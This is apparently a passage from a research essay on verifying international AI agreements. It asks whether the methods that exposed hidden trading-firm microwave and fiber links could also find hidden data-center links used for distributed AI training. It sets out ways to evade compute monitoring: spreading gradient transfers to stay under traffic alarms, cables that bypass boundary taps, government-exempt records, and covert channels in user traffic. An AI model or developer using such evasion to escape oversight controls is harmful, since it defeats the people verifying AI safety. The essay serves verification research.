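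A radio hop can only run from one known dish to another, but a conduit's endpoints don't necessarily show which two sites a fiber link joins. A strand in a conduit between Chicago and New Jersey may leave it in Pennsylvania, as the connection to Franklin did. A customer can also lease strands from several companies and join them end to end, so the link runs through many conduits and may not start or finish at the end of any of them.

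The equipment at the two ends of a fiber line determines how much data it carries. Microwave licenses list a data rate, but even the permit for Spread's trench could not have included one, because Spread sold dark fiber, which is fiber without that equipment.

Leases sometimes answer the first of these questions, and InterTubes relied on them heavily. But leases become public only when someone files or publishes them, and the company named in a lease may be an intermediary for someone else.

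### Wireless links without a license

Laser links, like fiber, don't appear in the license records. Trading firms in New Jersey use them to send prices through the air, a method called free-space optics. The beam travels without an artificial guide, as radio does, but its frequency is far above 3,000 GHz, the upper limit in the FCC's definition of radio, so it needs no spectrum license. A firm could therefore put a laser next to a microwave dish, aim both at the same tower, and need a license only for the dish.

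Firms often pair the laser with a radio, which makes the laser easier to find. MIT Technology Review's *Laser-Radio Links Upgrade the Internet* (2014) describes an AOptix device that combines a laser and a radio and adjusts its aim when wind moves the tower. Anova Technologies, which builds networks for financial firms, planned to use it in New Jersey. Schiff later reported in A-Team Insight that Anova's link between Secaucus and Carteret was running, with a one-way time of 94.5 microseconds. The two data centers are about 27 km apart, a distance light would cover in about 89 microseconds through air and about 133 through a perfectly straight fiber.

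The radio half of that network did leave a record. RCR Wireless' *Construction of AOptix/Anova trading network begins* reported that Anova had more than 5,000 FCC-registered licenses for its paths. An analyst could have used them to find the towers, and the lasers would have been in the same boxes as the radios. But Anova was about to install only hundreds of radios, so many of the licensed paths may not have had equipment yet. ICE, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, still sells a service that mixes the two. Its *New Jersey Metro* advertises an Anova route from Mahwah to Secaucus that combines high-frequency radio with lasers.

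A link that uses only lasers would not appear in the FCC's records. Anova has tested a laser system called Celeras that can give a customer 10 gigabits per second, more than fifty times the top rate on Webline's license for its Bridgewater tower. JSA reported in a company announcement that the test ran between working sites 5 km apart in New Jersey. Anova called that the longest range of any such system. An outsider could still spot the equipment on a roof or tower, and the short range makes long routes harder to hide. A route from Aurora to Carteret would need about 236 hops of 5 km each.

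## How much data AI sites exchange, and whether radio could carry it

AI developers now train single models across data centers hundreds of miles apart, but the capacity of the links between them varies widely. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) reports that Microsoft planned a network with a capacity of over 300 terabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a much smaller model over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, roughly a hundred-thousandth of Microsoft's planned capacity. Some radios could carry Google's traffic, but none could carry the traffic Microsoft planned for.

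### Microsoft's link from Wisconsin to Atlanta

Microsoft calls its largest AI data centers Fairwater. The first is in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and the second is near Atlanta. GeekWire puts them roughly 700 miles (1,130 km) apart, which is nearly the distance from Aurora to New Jersey.

Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had connected its sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes dedicated fiber-optic cables, some new and some bought years earlier. Microsoft chose distant sites because it needed more land and power than one place could offer. In the interview *Satya Nadella*, the company's chief executive told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that one training job can run across both regions.

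Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports over 120,000 "fiber miles" of new fiber in a year. Telecom companies usually count each strand separately, so this may be much less cable than it sounds. That much fiber would make about 145 strands along Spread Networks' 825-mile route, and Spread's tube held about 400.

The planned capacity would not need many strands either. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) puts typical new long-distance systems at 20 to 60 terabits per second for each pair of strands. A cable would therefore need 5 to 15 pairs to carry 300 terabits per second, and it would look like any other cable from the roadside.

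In September 2024, Patel and fellow analysts were the first to tell outsiders that Microsoft and OpenAI intended to connect very large campuses and train models across the country. Microsoft made its announcement 14 months later, but didn't give the cable's path, the number of strands or the link's capacity.

The buildings are much easier to follow. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* tracks the site with satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements. The images show cooling equipment, generators and a substation, but not which other site the computers are working with.

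Based on a post by Microsoft, Epoch AI also dates the opening of the first Wisconsin building to April 16, 2026, five months after Microsoft announced the connection. The cable may have been ready in November, and Microsoft could have used it for older computers, but the new building was not yet in full operation. Like a radio license, the announcement didn't prove that the whole system was working.

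### Google's training across regions

Google has trained models across several sites for longer. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google had trained Gemini 1 Ultra in more than one data center. They also described a group of Google campuses around Omaha, with three about 15 miles apart and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln. Google was connecting them with faster fiber. The analysts could identify the campuses but were partly guessing which buildings held the AI chips.

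Google's 2026 experiment covered much greater distances. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, trained a model with 12 billion parameters on eight groups of chips. One group was in the Midwest, two were in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.)

Conventional training over the same links was at least 10 to 20 times slower. The team calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning a large conventional run would arrange more bandwidth first, but it does show how little bandwidth the new method needs. Douillard notes that existing internet connections between data centers can supply 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Google therefore didn't need to dig a trench for new cable, which somebody might have noticed. The public knows about the experiment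 because Google published it.

### Which sites count as one cluster?

Proposals for AI agreements tend to focus on what a set of chips can do together, wherever the chips are. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cover any use of thousands of AI chips over several months. They want inspectors to look for hidden data centers and for large collections of chips scattered over many places.

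Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that distributed training will let many data centers act as one. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor fairly small sites, such as those with 5,000 chips. One of their proposals would give a group of, say, 128 chips fast internal connections but only a very slow one to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions in text, but they couldn't efficiently join a large training run.

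In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) suggest setting this limit at 1 to 10 megabits per second between nodes. A node is a server, or a group of tightly connected servers. The range may be slightly too low, since they estimate that a busy 72-chip node would need about 11.5 megabits per second just to serve users. They would let a developer negotiate a higher limit.

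A limit for each node is hard to turn into a limit for each site. A site with 5,000 chips in groups of 72 has about 70 nodes. If each node may send 10 megabits per second, the site may send about 700. A typical trading microwave link carries 150 megabits per second, which is 15 times the limit for one node but well within the total for the site. An inspector who measured only the traffic leaving the site could not tell whether every node was complying.

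### Sixteen terabits per exchange

In the usual way of training across several sites, each site has its own copy of the model. It works through a batch of data and calculates how to change the parameters. The sites then average their changes, update their copies and start the next step. Large models have a lot to exchange. For a trillion parameters at two bytes each:

10¹² × 2 bytes × 8 bits per byte = 16 terabits

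The time this takes depends on the link:

- one trading microwave link, at 150 megabits per second: about 30 hours
- all fifteen Chicago–New Jersey routes of 2012 combined, at 3.4 gigabits per second: 78 minutes
- a fiber link at 10 terabits per second: 1.6 seconds
- Microsoft's planned 300 terabits per second: 0.05 seconds

These figures are for two sites that each send one full set of changes while receiving the other's, over a link that runs at full speed, carries nothing else and never resends anything. They leave out the few milliseconds light takes to make the trip. With more sites, each has to send more. If eight sites pass their changes around a ring, each sends 2 × 7/8 = 1.75 times as much.

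A real training run repeats the exchange at every step. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider ten seconds a reasonable step time for training DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. If a trillion-parameter model also takes ten seconds per step, each site has to send an average of 1.6 terabits per second. Carrying that much data would require almost 10,700 trading microwave links in parallel.

### Sending less, and less often

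Developers can avoid most of this traffic. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains alone for many steps, and the sites then combine their total changes to the model. Google's 2026 version divides the model into 24 parts and sends one part at each step, so the sites exchange the whole model every 24 steps. Each part has two steps to arrive, and training continues in the meantime.

The sites can also round off the numbers they send. Douillard and colleagues tested this on a model with 2 billion parameters while simulating frequent hardware failures. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts data it wasn't trained on, so lower is better.

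| Bits per number | Change in validation loss | Average score, text tests | Average score, image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | – | 55.4 | 36.6 |
| 4 | +0.09% | 55.3 | 34.4 |
| 2 | +32% | 42.6 | 5.3 |
| 1 | +83% | 37.3 | 0.0 |

Rounding to four bits hardly hurt the text scores but may have slightly lowered the image scores. Rounding to two bits ruined the model. The first row shows the same training method without rounding, so the table doesn't compare DiLoCo with conventional training.

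Other tests in the study compare DiLoCo with conventional training. A DiLoCo model with 5 billion parameters scored 69.8 on text and 58.8 on images, against 70.1 and 58.7 for a conventionally trained one. After both models received the same further training, the DiLoCo model did worse on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4) and much better on a mathematics test (35.4 against 23.8). The two methods also gave similar results at 9 billion parameters, the largest size in these comparisons.

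Douillard and colleagues acknowledge a 2025 finding by Acker and colleagues that their version of DiLoCo produced worse models than conventional training, but they also cite Covenant-72B, a 2026 project that trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet.

If Google's settings worked equally well for a trillion parameters, two sites would need far less bandwidth:

- rounding to four bits: 16 terabits ÷ 4 = 4 terabits per exchange
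- one exchange every 24 steps: 4 terabits ÷ 24 ≈ 167 gigabits per step
- ten seconds per step: about 17 gigabits per second

That is 96 times less than before. Google's simulation gives a similar or larger reduction. With eight data centers, the requirement fell from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84, apparently for the model with 5 billion parameters. Scaling 0.84 in proportion to model size gives 168 gigabits per second for a trillion parameters. The larger model's steps would probably take longer, which would lower the requirement.

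Sites can also wait longer between exchanges. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained a model with 8 billion parameters on two nodes that shared changes only every 500 steps. Traffic between the nodes fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. They report that training still progressed but give no loss figure.

If sites exchanged changes every 500 training steps and rounded them to four bits, a trillion-parameter model would need 0.8 gigabits per second, which six trading microwave links could carry. But this is a big extrapolation, because the model would be over 100 times larger than any in Google's quality comparisons, and the sites would exchange changes about one-twentieth as often as in those tests.

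The traffic would also still break the proposed limit. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, each exchange produced a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, while answering users' questions took about 10 kilobytes per second. Their alarm, set at one megabyte per second, easily detected the spikes. They also set a second alarm at 2 gigabytes per hour. At four bits each, the changes to their model total 4 gigabytes, so a more careful cheat could avoid both alarms by spreading the transfer over a little more than two hours. The nodes would then have to train alone for over two hours between exchanges, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test how well this works.

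### What radio could carry

Millimeter-wave radios use much higher frequencies and wider channels than the traders' microwave links. Commercial models for the bands around 70 and 80 GHz typically carry 10 to 20 gigabits per second.

The next table assumes a trillion parameters, four-bit rounding and ten-second steps. The last column gives the number of steps each site would have to complete during one exchange.

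| Link | Rate | Time for one exchange | Steps per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trading microwave link | 150 Mbit/s | 7.4 hours | 2,667 |
| All fifteen routes of 2012 | 3.4 Gbit/s | 20 minutes | 118 |
| Millimeter-wave radio | 10 Gbit/s | 6.7 minutes | 40 |
| Faster millimeter-wave radio | 20 Gbit/s | 3.3 minutes | 20 |
| Fiber | 10 Tbit/s | 0.4 seconds | Less than 1 |

The faster millimeter-wave radio could just barely keep up with Google's schedule of one exchange every 24 steps. So the amount of data no longer rules out radio, even for a very large model, provided Google's method still works at that size.

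Smaller models need to exchange much less data. For Google's model with 12 billion parameters, a four-bit exchange is 48 gigabits. A single trading microwave link would take 320 seconds to send that, or about 13 seconds for each of the 24 steps. If each step took at least that long, two sites could train the model over one such link.

Distance is a bigger obstacle for the faster radios. Rain absorbs millimeter waves so strongly that hops are usually only a few kilometers long. At 5 km per hop, a route from Wisconsin to Atlanta would need about 226 hops, and heavy rain on any of them could interrupt it. Two of Google's campuses near Omaha are 15 miles (24 km) apart, so five hops would be enough to connect them.

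Even there, fiber would nearly always be the better choice. One pair of strands at 20 terabits per second carries as much as a thousand of the faster radios, and rain doesn't weaken its signal. Radio might make sense where a developer had to connect a site before a cable was ready, or wanted a backup.

### Why AI sites can accept a detour

The full exchange between two AI sites is about 31 billion times larger than a trader's 64-byte message, so the time it takes depends mostly on how much data the link can carry per second.

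If Microsoft's cable were 1,000 km longer than necessary, light would take another 5 milliseconds to travel through it. An exchange that takes 1.6 seconds at 10 terabits per second would then take 0.3% longer. With Google's method, the extra distance would usually add no time, because each part of the model has two whole steps to arrive. On the trading routes, by contrast, the five fastest networks of 2020 were within 10 microseconds of each other.

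AI developers care somewhat about delay. Microsoft made its connections as direct as it could, because chips in a conventional training run sit idle while they wait for data. At 300 terabits per second, the full exchange takes only 53 milliseconds, so an extra 5 milliseconds of delay would lengthen it by 9%.

Patel and colleagues expect delay to become the main limit in the long run, since adding fiber strands costs little once a trench is open. But in their own example, sending the data still takes much longer than the delay. The example has a model with 100 trillion parameters at four bytes each, and 5,000 terabits per second between sites. One exchange takes 0.64 seconds, while a round trip between the US coasts takes 0.043 seconds. A 300 km detour would add about 3 milliseconds to the round trip, or 0.5% of the exchange time.

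This freedom makes the cable's path much harder to guess. With 1,000 km to spare, a cable between Wisconsin and Atlanta could pass up to 900 km to either side of the direct line. A trading route with that much extra distance would have been slower than Spread's cable.

### Which links would appear in spectrum records?

Microsoft's link would leave no spectrum record because it runs over fiber. Google's experiment used existing connections between data centers, so it presumably left no new record either.

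A short radio link between neighboring sites could appear in public records. In the United States, a license for the 70 and 80 GHz bands covers the whole country, so an analyst would have to look for the licensee's separate registration of each link. A longer microwave route, carrying updates to a small model or very infrequent exchanges for a large one, would leave the same tower-by-tower trail as a trading network. Lasers and radios in license-free bands would leave no license record.

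Unlike the traders, a developer hiding a link between AI sites doesn't need radio's speed, and fiber would carry more data without leaving a spectrum license record.

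## Which parts of the method carry over to AI sites

A fiber link between two AI sites would not appear in a spectrum database. But outsiders found the trading networks using land deeds, planning files, photographs and market data as well as spectrum licenses, and some of these other sources have counterparts for fiber.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Records | Who hid from whom | Found | Missed | Confirmed by |
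|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago–New Jersey, 2012 | FCC microwave licenses | Trading firms from rivals | 15 complete routes | About 5 of an estimated 20 networks, at least 3 of them partly licensed | Faster reactions in New Jersey, which slowed in the rain |
| Chicago–New Jersey, 2020 | FCC microwave licenses | Trading firms from rivals | 9 complete networks and their history | Any network filed under several names | One operator's published latency, in part |
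| Owners of the shell companies | Contact details, deeds, court files | Trading firms from rivals and the press | The groups behind 4 of the 5 fastest networks of 2020 | Scientel's client | Mostly the firms' own statements |
| London–Frankfurt, 2014–2017 | Regulators' dossiers, planning files, photographs | Trading firms from rivals | Much of the western half | Most of the German part | Tower visits and the firms' planning applications |
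| Shortwave near Chicago, 2018 | Experimental licenses | Trading firms from rivals | 3 stations | A fourth, unless its antennas went up later | Site visits and a 2023 petition |
| Spread Networks' cable, 2009–2010 | A utility order and local news | A cable company from competitors | Nothing before the launch, as far as anyone knows | The whole route | Spread's announcement, then faster reactions |
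| US long-distance conduits, 2015 | Published maps, leases, permits | Cable companies from competitors, to varying degrees | 542 conduits | At least 13 users of one conduit | Internet traffic |

In the radio cases, outsiders found networks that their owners were trying to hide. Neither fiber case shows this, because there is no sign that anyone found Spread's cable before it opened, and the team that mapped the conduits started from maps the cable companies had published.

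### What the searches depended on

The trading firms were legally required to file. Anyone who digs a trench for a new cable also has to file, but usually only for one stretch of road at a time, as Zayo did in Mercer County. Leasing strands in an existing cable may not require any filing.

The firms also had a selfish reason to obey the licensing rules, because the owner of an unlicensed link could not have complained if a rival later pointed a beam across it. Fiber doesn't face that kind of interference, but digging can damage it, and the closest equivalent to a license's protection is the 811 system. In the United States, anyone planning to dig calls 811, and a local center alerts the owners of nearby lines, so cable owners have a reason to tell the center roughly where their cables are. However, the centers don't publish their maps, and they don't need to know who leases which strand.

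Anyone could read the radio filings, but if an AI agreement required developers to declare their links, the public might never see the declarations. Baker and colleagues want developers to report their computing clusters confidentially, to protect trade secrets. If links were reported the same way, hobbyists like Laumonier and Van Valzah couldn't compare the reports with what they saw from the road.

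A radio license also lists both ends of a hop, but a digging permit doesn't show which two sites a cable in the trench will connect.

The method's reliance on known destinations carries over only partly. The traders had only a few buildings to connect. Large AI sites are also hard to hide, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, expects intelligence agencies to know where most of them are. But any AI site could connect to any other, so even 20 sites would have 190 possible pairs. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, which would have about 125,000 possible pairs.

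Geometry doesn't help much either, because an AI link can take a detour of hundreds of kilometers that would have ruined a trading route.

The independent check on use may be the hardest condition to replace. Even for the trading networks, licenses were only "a first approach", according to *a project outcomes report*, because the owners keep the real performance secret. Tick data filled some of that gap because the exchanges time-stamped every reaction, but training a model produces no public time stamps.

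Power meters might also reveal a link between two sites, if inspectors could install them. In conventional training across two sites, the chips at both compute and then wait for data, so their power use should rise and fall together. An outage at one site would expose the link much as rain on the towers does, because the other site would soon have to stop too. Neither test would work well on Google's newer method, in which each site trains mostly alone and keeps running when another fails.

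The last condition, skilled rivals with a reason to look, holds fairly well. Laughlin and colleagues estimated that faster links were worth about $0.5 billion in SPY trades alone between April 2010 and August 2012, so traders had a strong reason to study each other's networks. They also had many people to ask, since at least thirteen manufacturers had developed radios for this market. The network engineer Kuhnke wrote in *60 ms cross-continent* (2020) that the shortwave stations near Chicago were "well known to those in the industry". Competitors may therefore have already known what the public learned from Van Valzah in 2018.

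AI developers also have rivals, suppliers and former employees who could reveal links between sites. Industry analysts reported Microsoft's plan to link distant campuses well before the company did, though not where the cable would run.

### Did the license do all the work?

Anything hundreds of kilometers long arguably leaves a paper trail, whatever the technology. There is a deed for Jump's field in Aurora. Vigilant and New Line had to apply for planning permission in Kent, so ISPreview's *1000ft Masts for Financial Trades Could Boost Broadband in Kent* (2016) could name both firms ten months before the council voted. Scientel's lawsuit against a former employee revealed a link from Aurora to New Jersey. Bhattacherjee and colleagues note that earlier accounts relied on "sources of information as esoteric as details of court cases on real estate".

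Even Spread had to tell New Jersey who owned it more than a year before the launch. On this view, verifiers should start at the known AI sites, collect every permit, lease and utility order they can get, and combine these records rather than wait for a perfect database.

A pessimist would answer that most of those papers, including the deed to Jump's field, only added detail to networks that were already in the license records. Deeds and lawsuits helped people work out who owned a network but rarely showed where it ran. The licenses gave the position of every tower in a standard format, in a database anyone could search by location, and nothing like that exists for fiber.

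The best test of these views is to look at places where the licenses were missing. In Germany, Laumonier had only hints, and the map largely stopped at the border. In Spread's case, the documents existed, but apparently nobody put them together. The shortwave case is milder, since the licenses were public but in a different database.

The method mostly doesn't carry over to finding where a link between AI sites runs, but there is a good case that it can help identify who is behind one. The map of US conduits is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. It was made by joining up scattered paperwork on fiber, but not to find a cable whose owner had kept quiet about it.

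Inspectors would have some advantages over the people who failed to notice Spread. They would already suspect a link and have a list of sites to start from, and an agreement could give them the right to demand leases. In a country that keeps honest files, combining partial records seems worth trying for inspectors with these advantages, but it is unlikely to work without them.

### When the cheat writes the records

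The trading firms were hiding from competitors and seem to have been fairly careful with the regulator. They filed accurate coordinates and accepted restrictions. According to ExperimentalRadio.News, the FCC attached 16 conditions to the experimental license for the stations of Jump and Virtu's venture. The firms' compliance is in dispute, since Skywave has accused them of using such licenses for commercial networks. License records also can't show how common violations were, because a firm that never applied for a license would not be in them.

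An AI developer that broke an agreement without its own government's knowledge would, like a trading firm, still need permits from officials who didn't know what it was doing. A state that broke the agreement itself could tell those officials what to publish.

A government might be able to hide a radio link without falsifying any records. The FCC's public database already omits the US government's own links, because stations that the federal government owns and operates are exempt from FCC licensing under the Communications Act. NTIA assigns their frequencies instead and records them in the Government Master File, which it doesn't publish. If a federal agency had built Jefferson's route on the same towers with the same radios, Laughlin and colleagues' software would not have found it.

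Governments also withhold records of private links. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, explains its reasons in *MBNL on site at specific locations*, which concerns radio links belonging to the shareholders of MBNL, a company that manages mobile network sites. Ofcom expected even a request for fewer locations to raise national security concerns, because people could combine the answers to several requests. Ofcom was trying to prevent the same joining of partial records that the optimist recommends to verifiers, though its reasons had nothing to do with AI.

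An agreement could try to keep the records open. The draft treaty notes that numerous arms control agreements forbid parties from interfering with each other's "national technical means", a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites. A similar rule could forbid a government from closing its permit files or withholding them under a security exemption. This would make concealment easier to notice, but the records could still contain false entries.

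Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, assumes that a state breaking the rules would still want to appear compliant, as a trading firm does. Such a state can't refuse inspections or shut down every public register soon after signing an agreement. It has to behave normally while it cheats, which leaves more for an inspector to find.

### How many links did nobody find?

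A map of the networks that people found can't show how many they missed. Missed links matter more for an AI agreement than they did for the trading studies. Laughlin and colleagues' ranking of the fastest networks would have stayed the same if they had overlooked a slow one, but a single overlooked link between AI sites could be the entire violation.

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has one hidden link, searches for it and finds nothing. The chance that the link exists falls to 9% if the search would find such a link 90% of the time, but only to 44% if it would find one 20% of the time. None of the trading cases gives a reliable detection rate for this calculation.

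Two separate searches can give a rough idea of what is missing. Biologists use this method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them and see how many of the next catch have marks. If both catches are random:

total ≈ first catch × second catch ÷ number in both

The shortwave stations provide two such lists. The trading firms' 2023 petition names eight shell companies, and Wilson's survey around Chicago found ten licensees, five of which are also in the petition. The estimated total is therefore 8 × 10 ÷ 5 = 16. The two lists contain 13 different names, so about three would be missing from both.

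That estimate is shaky. The petition isn't limited to Chicago, and Wilson did the survey after it came out, so the lists may not be independent. More seriously, a company that takes care to stay out of one list will probably stay out of the other too, which makes the estimate too low. Somebody hiding a link from inspectors would do the same.

Gaps within a single network are easier to notice. Radyn's copy of the Converge license for the *Flash Boys* tower lists three Pennsylvania sites as PA-006A, PA-010A and PA-011A. Converge had therefore probably considered at least eleven sites in the state, so an analyst who had found only three would know to keep looking. But numbering can't reveal a network that has left no records.

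The parties to an agreement could better measure the detection rate by letting a few companies set up links without telling the inspectors, then counting how many the inspectors find. This would still measure only how well the inspectors find links hidden in ways the companies thought of.

### Watching the cables where they leave the building

Current proposals for AI verification would mostly have inspectors monitor the declared sites and check the data going in and out, rather than search for cables. With 20 sites, inspectors would watch 20 boundaries instead of investigating 190 pairs of sites, and the path of a cable would not matter.

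Cankaya says the best place for network taps is on the "few fiber uplinks leaving the building", where they copy the traffic without interrupting it. Cankaya estimates that these taps would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data center, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Taps on the much heavier traffic between chips inside the building would cost about 0.2 to 1.5%. The German stock exchange already uses similar taps in its trading network.

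Developers would not want inspectors to read their traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way around this:

1. A device at the boundary computes a hash of everything that enters or leaves. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes and doesn't reveal the data.
2. The inspectors receive only the hashes. Optical splitters, which send a copy of the light down a second fiber, let the operator check that nothing else goes to them.
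3. The operator keeps the original data.
4. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work would have produced it.

If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record.

Hashes could also give fiber links something like the call signs that connect two radio licenses, so that an inspector could see both ends of a link. If two declared sites exchanged data through their monitored cables, the same hash should appear in the outgoing log of one and the incoming log of the other. This would work only if both devices divided the traffic in the same way and nothing altered the data in between.

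Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, whereas a single link at the edge of a data center typically runs at 100 gigabits per second. They point out that other teams have built equipment that does part of the job at that speed.

A site could still hide some information in its ordinary answers to users. For a site with 200,000 chips, the estimated worst case is about 40 megabits per second. That is enough to send out a finished one-terabyte model secretly in under three days, but it is poorly suited to training one, because sending one set of changes to a trillion-parameter model would take 28 hours, even with each number rounded to four bits. Reaching that rate would also require every chip to be answering users, which would leave none for training.

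### Cables around the tap and sites nobody declared

A boundary tap covers all outside traffic only if the site has no other connection. Cankaya and colleagues state this assumption and leave the physical monitoring to others. But an undeclared link would most likely be a cable that bypasses the tap, so inspectors would still have to search for cables. They would search the walls, ducts and roof of a building they can enter, rather than hundreds of kilometers of countryside.

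Taps don't help with undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues treat hidden use of known data centers and hidden data centers as separate problems, and warn that a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the easiest way through. The taps address the first problem, and Cankaya and colleagues say the second is fully outside their scope. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise acknowledges that its checks on training runs can't rule out work in secret data centers.

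The draft treaty would gather AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors can count them. To find chips kept elsewhere, Scher and Thiergart suggest using human sources, signals intelligence and close study of power grids. They estimate that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips need about 130 megawatts, which is hard to hide. At the same rate, a site with 5,000 chips needs only 6.5 megawatts. The amount of computing chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so in three years the same computing could need about 1.6 megawatts.

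Links between AI sites are important because of small sites. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many data centers with little loss of efficiency, so verification has to include small ones. They think rules on computing in data centers are impossible to verify today but could be verified after about five years of serious effort. Satellites and spies can show the broad features of a state's computing, such as its investment in chips and power plants, but Harack and colleagues think these methods are of limited use for seeing what the chips are doing.

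*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether heat, sound or images would reveal computers on the seabed, though it is unclear whether anybody could build them at the scale needed to train a leading model. A seabed site would also need a data connection. If it were training a model together with a declared site, inspectors might find the connection where it entered the declared site, even without knowing where the other end was.
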